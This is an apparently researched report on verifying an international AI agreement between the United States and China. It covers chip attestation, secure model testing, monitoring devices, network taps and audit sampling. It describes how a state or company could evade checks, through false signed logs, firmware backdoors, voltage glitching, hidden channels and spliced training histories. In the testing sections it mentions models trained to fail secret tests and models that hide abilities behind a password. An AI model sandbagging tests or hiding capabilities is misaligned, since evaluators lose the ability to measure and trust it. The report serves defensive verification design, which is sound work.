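Showing that a data centre did no large training run is harder, because the evidence has to cover everything its chips did. Suppose the operators of a site with 100,000 Ascend 910A chips declare that it only answers users' requests. If they secretly used a tenth of the chips for training, they could complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations in about 113 days, at the speed assumed earlier for these chips. Huawei could sign false logs that showed all 100,000 chips answering users' requests.

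A government might gain more from this deception than from any other in the table, and it could order the vendor to help. Power meters might not expose it, since busy chips use a lot of electricity whether they are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a Verifier could reliably use power data to distinguish the two when a state was trying to hide the difference.

The Verifier could instead repeat some of the declared jobs on computers it trusts. If a tenth of the records were false and it repeated 50 jobs chosen at random, it would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one with a false record. It would also have to time the jobs, because the operators could run genuine ones quickly and claim they took longer. Both governments would need to trust the computers that repeated the work, and Scher and Thiergart call that a tall order.

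Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a data centre could have groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. According to Harack and colleagues, their calculations suggest a limit of around one megabit per second. At that speed, a link can carry about 20,000 words of text per second, which is plenty for answering users. But the groups would need about 36 hours to exchange one full set of corrections to a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without needing signatures from Chinese chips.

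### Identifying the deployed model

An agreement might let a company release a model only after an approved test. The Verifier would then need to know that the released model was the one tested. Scher and Thiergart describe how a trusted execution environment (TEE) could sign a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again when the model is in use, so that an inspector could compare the two hashes.

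A company that substituted a stronger, untested model would gain customers. The Chinese government might protect a successful company, but it might also resent a private company for putting the whole agreement at risk. If it did, the company could not easily get Huawei to sign a false hash.

If the model is public, American evaluators can also test it themselves. If the approved model answered 15% of a set of hard questions correctly and the released one answers 60%, a hundred new questions would almost certainly reveal the change. The evaluators should use ordinary customer accounts, since the company could otherwise send their questions to the approved model.

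They could not do this with a model that a ministry or laboratory used only internally. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for its economic effects and gathering intelligence, but they think two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, would be hard to detect. The United States might then have little evidence beyond a signature from a vendor that answers to the model's owner.

### A secret test of a secret model

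Suppose an agreement forbids companies from releasing any model that can give substantial help with making biological weapons. American evaluators have written 1,000 questions to measure this ability. They keep the questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail them. A Chinese company has a model with 100 billion parameters and won't let the weights leave its premises. The two sides agree to run the test in a Chinese secure enclave in the company's data centre.

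1. Both sides read the program that will ask the questions and mark the answers. It can output only the final score. Each side computes the program's hash.
2. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights.
3. The enclave produces a report with the program's hash and a public key for encrypted messages. The evaluators follow the signatures up to the Chinese maker's root key.
4. The evaluators encrypt the questions with the enclave's public key and send them. The company loads the weights.
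5. The program checks the weights against the published hash and runs the test. The enclave signs the score.
6. The program deletes the questions and the weights from the enclave's memory.

Something similar already works between parties that trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the American company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

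China has good reason to be satisfied with the procedure, because even thousands of tests would reveal almost nothing about the weights. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while the weights take up about 1.6 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter. The company can also read the program in advance and disconnect the server from the network. It might still worry about the purpose of a hidden question. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that finds out whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. A rival could use the result to learn how to hide from the model.

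The American evaluators have much less protection. The key in step 3 might belong to a program on a laptop, like the one that posed as chip number 4071. The company could then read every question as it arrived, and the evaluators would see only valid signatures. The company could also train its next models to fail those questions, so later reports might be genuine and still give a misleadingly low score.

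The evaluators also couldn't be sure that the declared model took the test. Dishonest firmware could report the published hash while running a weaker model. Anyone with a certified key could even sign a made-up score without running a model.

The evaluators could put an invented fact in some of the questions and check whether later Chinese models could reproduce it. This might catch a company that had carelessly added the questions to its training data, but it would not catch one whose staff had read the questions and written a filter to block similar requests.

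A trustworthy chip would solve these problems, but not the problem of hidden abilities. Harack and colleagues describe models that reveal some of their abilities only when the user supplies a password. If such a model were tested without the password, the chip would sign an accurate score that was a poor measure of what the model could do for its owner.

### The same test on American hardware

Now suppose the server in the Chinese data centre has an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators. The evaluators can trust the report more, because China would have to attack the machine physically instead of giving its maker an order. But China still holds the machine, and Harack and colleagues write that "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance", at least where the great powers are concerned.

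A single test of a model is easier to guard than a data centre because it might need only one server for a few hours. American inspectors could bring the server and stay beside it until the test ended. China would worry that American firmware might copy the model's weights, but if Chinese technicians controlled the network cable, the weights could leave only inside the machine. Both sides would have a reason to destroy the memory afterwards, since it could hold both China's weights and the Americans' test questions.

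If the server were moved to the United States, the evaluators could guard the questions easily, but the company would have to send its weights to a rival country. Using a Chinese server there would be the worst choice for both sides.

| Hardware and place | The company's weights | The evaluators' questions | The score, as seen by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, in China | Well protected | Open to the maker and its government | Not credible without other evidence |
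| American, in China | Protected if China controls the network and the memory | Protected if inspectors guard the machine | Fairly credible if inspectors guard the machine |
| American, in the United States | At risk | Well protected | Credible |
| Chinese, in the United States | At risk from physical attacks | Safer, if the evaluators control the network | Still open to falsification by the firmware |

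Chinese evaluators testing an American company's model would have the same difficulties in reverse. An American enclave in the United States would protect the American weights well, but would give the evaluators little assurance that their questions stayed secret or that the score was accurate. They might ask to bring an Ascend server, which current American rules would not allow without special permission.

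Harack and colleagues would prefer to run such tests in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides inspect and guard. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if it feared a physical attack. Neither side would then have the machine to itself, but this arrangement would not settle who makes the chips. Harack and colleagues also say that some of the security problems of such a site have no publicly known solutions, and that the need for mutual inspection would make these problems harder.

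### Uses that survive a dishonest vendor

Chinese attestation is more useful where the Chinese government has no reason to lie, or where a lie would not help it.

**Protecting China's own secrets.** China can reasonably trust its own enclaves to hide weights and training data from inspectors, other Chinese companies and the data centre's staff. This would help the United States indirectly, since China might accept more intrusive checks if it felt its secrets were safe. American officials could send their analysis programs into a Chinese enclave, as long as the programs contained nothing they needed to hide.

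**Helping Beijing check its own companies.** To comply with an agreement, the Chinese government would have to check its own AI companies. Attestation could help because a startup that broke the rules could not normally get Huawei to sign a false report. Ansari also considers TEEs well suited to domestic regulation. This use requires the chipmaker to be separate from the company being inspected. Huawei and Alibaba develop both AI models and chips, so Beijing would need other evidence about them.

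Good domestic checks would also make it easier to assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one might indicate complicity. If Chinese regulators received signed reports from every large data centre, they would find it harder to claim they hadn't known about a violation.

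A Chinese-rooted attestation could catch accidents and insiders. An operator might install the wrong version of a model, or an engineer might use a cluster at night for a private training run. Either way, the measurement would differ from the approved one, and neither person could order the vendor to hide it. If both governments received the reports automatically, they could discuss an innocent mistake before it became a diplomatic crisis.

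**Fixing a record.** A state can publish the hash of a document now and reveal the document later, and anyone can check that it has not changed. Harack and colleagues describe a more flexible version, cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to a list of sensitive sites without revealing it, then reveals individual entries when challenged. Suppose China commits to such a list in March, and in June the United States asks to see the entry for a suspicious building. If the building is not on the list, China cannot add it without changing the published hash.

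The hash does this without requiring trust in a chip maker. Chip-signed logs would add detail, such as which program each accelerator ran in a given hour. If the logs were false, this detail would make it more likely that a leaked file, a captured server or a whistleblower would contradict them.

### The cost of a signed lie

It might seem that China would hesitate to sign a statement that could later prove false. A government weighing whether to cheat would compare its gain $G$ with the cost of exposure $C$ and the chance of exposure $q$. It would hold back if

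$$qC > G$$

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from cheating and lose 50 if exposed. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%. If a signature made exposure more embarrassing and raised the loss to 60, that threshold would fall to about 17%. Inspections that raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would make much more difference, because 10% is below both thresholds and 30% is above them.

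A signature does prevent China from blaming a mistranslation or a careless official, and other countries could check the signature for themselves. One proven forgery would also cast doubt on every other chip certified under the same root key, which might worry Huawei's foreign customers. Harack and colleagues make a related argument about national regulators that formally approve an AI training algorithm. They expect the approval to make the consequences of being caught worse, and so make cheating slightly less attractive.

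But a valid signature on a false report doesn't prove who signed it. Buhren and colleagues extracted working keys from AMD processors, so China could say that thieves had done the same to a Huawei chip. The United States would also need evidence from another source to show that the report was false. If that evidence came from a spy, American officials might be unwilling to publish it.

Exposure can also come too late. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A secret training run might take only a few months, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from it could accept being exposed the following year.

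The fear of exposure therefore restrains companies better than it restrains a government with a great deal to gain. It also works only if one party can't defeat all the checks together. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheater with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has only a 1% chance of evading both. This is true only if the checks are independent, so a Huawei log could be paired with an American inspector but not with a second Huawei log.

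### What the main studies assume about vendors

The main verification studies agree that TEEs could be useful, but differ on how soon, and on how much to trust the companies that make them.

Baker and colleagues are the most explicit about dishonest vendors. They think on-chip checks could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other kind, but they have a low opinion of current chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. One hardware expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had managed to obtain.

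Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. One of their two main proposals uses the confidential computing in existing chips, and they think states could introduce it quickly. Their four deliberately pessimistic assumptions include developers being able to spread training over many small sites, but not a chip maker helping its government cheat. They do recognise that the confidential computing proposal depends on an intact root of trust, and they suggest monitoring chips from the factory onwards.

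The two studies also disagree about what a Verifier could learn by dissecting chips. Baker and colleagues think laboratories could examine a random sample quickly enough to find hidden circuits, though at considerable expense. Harack and colleagues reply that nobody can prove two advanced chips are identical, so finding no hidden circuits in the sample doesn't show that the other chips have none. Their objection is stronger where a single altered chip would do serious harm, such as by leaking secret test questions, than where a cheater would need to alter many chips.

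Scher and Thiergart fall between the two. They think authenticating models in TEEs is nearly solved in theory, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They think secure testing might take several more years if the chips turned out to have unfixable flaws. In November 2024 they also objected that Nvidia's confidential computing worked with only one accelerator at a time, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested it on eight.

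Ansari's review says that using TEEs to prove what an AI accelerator ran still requires research and development before governments could rely on it, but lists remote attestation among the tools for agreements between countries that don't fully trust each other, such as the United States and China. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from a state, because one change could affect a whole production run.

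Ansari proposes that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find, even if the hardware can't prevent it. This standard would work against a data centre that drilled into its own chips, but not against a vendor that certified a key held on a laptop, because no chip would have been tampered with.

The review also argues that governments can require new security features only while a few companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) make nearly all advanced chips, and estimates that this opportunity might close between about 2032 and 2036. The US and its allies already have little power to require these features in chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so they would depend on the Chinese government's agreement.

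## Ways to verify without relying on the inspected state's chip vendor

Huawei and Hygon could deceive a Verifier because they sign their chips' firmware, certify the chips' keys and design the circuits. An agreement might take away their power to approve firmware, or it might rely on evidence collected with equipment that other parties made. Either way, the United States would still have to trust some things, but it could inspect, guard or build most of them itself.

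### Transferring approval of a chip's software

Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier who distrusts a chip's vendor could perhaps take over approval of the chip's firmware through key revocation, a standard way to make a device stop accepting a key. An Ascend chip would then reject firmware that only Huawei had signed. China would probably insist on the joint signatures suggested earlier for updates, because if the United States had sole control, it could refuse to sign urgent repairs.

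The Verifier would still need to know that the approved firmware stayed in place between checks, since many chips have an option to disable secure boot. Baker and colleagues propose an update that removes this option, or a hardware counter that increases whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

But the chip that checks the new signature would still contain Huawei's circuits. Suppose the designer had added a few hundred transistors that make the chip accept any firmware once a certain 128-bit number appears on one of its inputs. Inspectors could test the chip for years without guessing that number, while the operators could enter it at any time. Revoking a key changes which signatures the chip is supposed to accept, but doesn't affect a circuit that bypasses the signature check.

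The transfer also leaves Huawei able to certify a key stored on a laptop, because approving firmware and certifying chips' keys are separate powers. Inspectors could have each chip generate a new key in front of them and certify it themselves, but they would then depend on Huawei's random number generator. The data centre's operators could also attack the chip's check of the firmware signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a common method, which is to disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check so that it wrongly accepts the firmware.

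Key revocation is a mature technique, but it may not work on chips already in use. Nobody can reset the fuses that usually identify the maker's root key, so an Ascend chip would need spare fuses for another key and boot code that could use them. It is unclear whether any Ascend model has both.

### An open monitoring chip that both sides inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small monitoring chip, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip or small group of chips, a design usually called flexHEG. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out. It could then sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. A sealed enclosure would erase the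 processor's keys if anyone tried to open it, and several states would have to sign any change to the processor's rules.

A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing how the accelerator works. American and Chinese engineers could review the design, watch the factory, and take apart randomly chosen chips. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, so it does not have to rely on what the accelerator reports about itself. A company other than Huawei could build it into a replacement network card for existing servers.

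Nuclear arms control gives reason for doubt. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show only a pass or a fail. The host country needs to know that the device can't leak the warhead's design, and the inspectors need to know that it has no hidden switch to make a fake warhead pass. After thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides, because neither side could fully trust the electronics.

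In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises against chips that both sides must trust, partly because of this history. The draft quotes Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, who wrote in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* that there was "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

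Kütt and Glaser responded by using a 1970s processor, the 6502, which has about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. Their prototype, built around an Apple IIe computer, could tell similar radiation sources apart in two to three minutes. AI monitoring needs a much faster processor. The prototype's 6502 runs at a million cycles per second, so even at one byte per cycle it would need almost 17 hours to read what the link between two Ascend 910A chips can carry in one second.

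Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build confidence in a faster guarantee processor. Laboratories could compare the published design with scans of randomly sampled processors. Baker and colleagues explain that a laboratory could speed this up for a 100-layer chip by taking 100 copies and stripping each one down to a different layer. Designers could also use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may be easier to inspect, and a factory can't easily sabotage a circuit whose layout it doesn't know in advance.

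A third option is to run the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different makers and take a majority vote. This seems the most promising, because nobody has to prove that any single chip is clean, and two makers would have to cheat in the same way to change the result. But Petrie and Aarne warn that using several makers may give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the AI chips.

The arms control objection is a strong reason not to rely on flexHEG alone, but a weaker reason not to use it as one of several safeguards, since the inspections could still catch cruder tampering.

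Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but by their own estimate that is unrealistic for guarantee processors built into new accelerators. They estimate that adding the feature to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced AI. If chip makers began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Add-on devices would be quicker to deploy but easier to disconnect.

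The enclosure is another difficulty. In 2025 only four devices on sale had the highest American rating for tamper resistance, and engineers would have to adapt such designs to the heat of an AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a registry of chips and inspections for signs of tampering, because the enclosures may not be perfect.

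### Separate devices joined by glass

In Cankaya's design, neither side relies on a chip it didn't make, even after inspecting it. Each country brings its own devices, and the only parts both must trust are simple ones, such as optical fittings and enclosures. A fibre splitter copies a signal into two fibres. The simplest kind is made of fused glass strands, which an inspector can check under a microscope. A data diode lets signals travel in only one direction. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass.

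Suppose China declares that a group of several hundred Ascend chips only answers users' questions. The group's only link to the outside is a fibre with an American tap, a device that hashes the traffic. A user asks for a summary of a contract.

1. The question arrives through the fibre and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter gives the tap a copy of both.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins. It sends out nothing except hashes.
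3. Chinese equipment converts each outgoing hash from light to electricity and back again, and can vary the timing, which removes any message hidden in the signal. A splitter returns a copy to the tap, so the Americans can confirm that China hasn't altered the hash.
4. Both governments store the hash. China recomputes it from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and notes which slices contain the summary.
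5. Weeks later, the United States picks that hash at random and sends it through a data diode into a sealed audit room inside the data centre.
6. China supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Three separate sets of computers, which the United States, China and a third party respectively trust, check the traffic against the hash. They run the model again, compare the answers, and check that the agreement allows this model and this use.
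8. If the three agree, the room releases the result. When there is no problem, this can be just the hash that the United States asked about. Splitters show both governments exactly what left the room.

China fails the audit if it can't produce traffic that matches the hash. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different answer, China may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree, the room releases nothing. An American computer could be programmed to disagree, which would leak one bit each time, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

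Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the type of chip and the order in which it adds numbers. Cankaya proposes that operators record these details, including how many requests the chips processed together. A software demonstration reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion parameters. Somebody would have to repeat this demonstration for Ascend chips.

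The United States would no longer have to trust Huawei's signatures, but it would have to be sure the tap captured all the traffic. Guards and cameras would have to watch for extra cables, and sensors would have to detect radio signals and sound. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden channels at the servers below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 50 years, but a short text answer would take a few seconds. China would need even stricter protection for the audit room, where American machines would handle its models and customers' data.

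Many of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya lists basic open questions, such as how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. The aim of deploying it within weeks or months looks optimistic unless engineers build and attack a prototype first.

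### Using an accelerator that nobody trusts

The American computers in the audit room need modern accelerators to run large models quickly. These accelerators have billions of transistors and a lot of software, so even American ones might have flaws that Chinese hackers could exploit. Cankaya therefore divides the work between a small trusted device, the instructor, which manages the check, and a fast untrusted accelerator, the executor, which does the arithmetic. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but withholds the answer that China claims.

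Suppose the claim is that 3,127 times 4,889 equals 15,287,903. The instructor sends the executor only the two factors, so the executor has to calculate the product. The instructor then compares the result with the claimed product itself. If it had sent the claimed product too, a corrupted executor could have confirmed it without calculating anything. A device small enough to check thoroughly can do the comparison. The same method works when the inputs are a model and a prompt and the answer is a long list of numbers from inside the model.

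The method can fail if China supplies both the inputs and the chip that processes them. A Chinese engineer could hide the false answer in the model's weights and design the accelerator to find it there. Using an Ascend chip would make it easier to reproduce the original rounding but would also create this danger. As a further check, Baker and colleagues recommend converting the inspected state's code to run on the Verifier's own hardware. The Verifier would then accept small rounding differences but not a completely different answer. They also mention emulating the foreign chip in software, but one expert told them this could be about 10,000 times slower.

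### Two signatures from rival roots

A Verifier could also demand attestations that lead to two root keys, one Chinese and one American. Some Chinese companies already combine reports from a module and a Hygon processor in this way, though not with rival governments behind them. The chance that both reports are false is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ means that the Chinese-rooted report is false and $B$ that the American-rooted one is. If the Chinese government has decided to cheat and can give the vendor orders, $P(A)$ is 1. The Verifier's protection then depends entirely on the second factor, the chance that the American-rooted report is false as well.

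| Chinese-rooted report | American-rooted report | What the United States can believe |
|---|---|---|
| A Hygon processor signs the hash of a program | A module signs that it is in the same rack | The module is there, but the program could be anything |
| A Hygon processor signs the hash of a program | A module signs the hash that the Hygon processor gave it | The same, because the module only repeats the claim |
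| A Huawei network card signs the hash of the traffic on a fibre | An American tap signs its own hash of the same traffic | The hash is right |
| As above | China has extracted the tap's key | Nothing, because China can sign both reports |

In the second row $P(B \mid A)$ is also 1, although the two reports agree perfectly. Requiring both signatures therefore helps only if each device observes the same fact independently and neither government controls both devices. Physical possession can amount to control, because a state that holds an American chip for years may extract its keys.

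In the third row, the United States could have relied on its own tap alone. The Chinese signature makes it harder for China to claim later that the tap's records were false, and it protects China from records that the Americans invented.

Two devices can easily monitor the same fibre, but neither can observe what runs inside the other, so paired signatures are better suited to network traffic than to programs. Software for checking both kinds of report already exists, but there is not yet a device with an American root of trust that can observe the fact being verified and remain secure in a Chinese building.

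### How many records to check

Auditors can't repeat every calculation in a data centre. Suppose a share $p$ of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ random checks all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that would still have a 5% chance of escaping, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

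$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 checks all pass, the Verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, but 1% covers more records in a larger one. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 accelerators answer 17 billion requests a day, so 1% would be 170 million requests.

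The rule assumes the record is complete. Sampling can't find work on an untapped link or at a secret site, because that work never enters the record. China must also commit to the records before the United States chooses which ones to check, and must be unable to predict the choice. Otherwise the operators could keep genuine records only for the items they expected an auditor to pick.

The records should also cover similar amounts of computing, or the auditors should pick the larger ones more often. If one of 10,000 records covered a week of secret training, 300 random checks would have only about a 3% chance of picking it.

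Finally, the formula assumes a check always exposes a false record and never fails a genuine one. If a check catches only half of false records, 300 passes limit cheating to 2% instead of 1%. If one genuine record in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault, an honest data centre facing 300 checks a day would fail at least one on about a quarter of days. Cankaya recommends testing the system for typical faults in advance and agreeing on how to investigate them, since an unexplained mismatch gives a cheater an excuse and might lead the other side to accuse an honest operator.

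### Costs and physical access

The checks could require little hardware. One alternative to the audit room is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. China could produce the proof on its own chips, because a false proof would fail the test no matter who made it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). Three such accelerators could produce 300 proofs a day. A model 100 times larger might need about 30 accelerators to produce the same number, if proving time keeps growing with model size at the measured rate. But these proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and a verifier would still need taps to record what the chips had done.

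Equipment for a whole data centre would cost more. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 accelerators at the $25,000 assumed earlier, that means less than $250 million, and ideally less than $25 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in normal circumstances and 20% with support from the highest level. Replacing insecure accelerators would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million Nvidia H100s at $120 billion. This is a strong argument for devices that fit existing servers.

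| Approach | What China would have to allow | What would probably take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring approval of firmware | A change to the boot keys of its chips | Replacing chips that can't accept another key |
| FlexHEG | A foreign-inspected device beside each AI chip or group | Designing the device and its enclosure |
| Cankaya's design | Permanent monitoring of the building and an audit room with American computers | Building and attacking a full prototype |
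| Rival roots | American-rooted devices that it can't tamper with unseen | Finding a fact that both devices can observe |

China may find the permanent monitoring harder to accept than the cost. But such monitoring has a precedent. For more than a decade from 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often make up for immature technology. A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to offer more access than one that could wait for better devices.

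### Large training runs

These methods work best on data centres that answer users' questions, where a few hundred chips can form a closed group and only text needs to cross the boundary. In a large training run, the chips exchange so much data that the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to read the fastest links inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the data from one such tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of the light signal instead, but engineers are still testing whether this works at the necessary speeds.

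Auditors would also have to repeat parts of the training. The operators would save the model's weights at regular intervals, and the auditors would pick two consecutive copies and check that the declared code and data produce the second from the first. If a run of $10^{25}$ operations were divided into 10,000 such segments, checking 300 of them would repeat 3% of the run. That would take 1,000 accelerators as fast as the Ascend 910A about 34 days. Shorter segments would require less computation per check but more saved copies, and 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters already fill about 2 petabytes.

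A cheater could also join pieces of different training runs into one false history, in which every segment would be genuine except at the joins. With two joins among the 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have only about a 6% chance of finding one. Tests that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, could be run on every segment and might expose the joins. Baker and colleagues list many such tests, including requiring a random starting point and checking that memorization is strongest for the most recent training data, but they say it is unclear which combination would rule out every forgery.

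Some newer training methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Auditors might then be able to check one group at a time, without taking over a whole cluster. But these methods would also make it easier to spread a secret training run over many small sites that have no taps.
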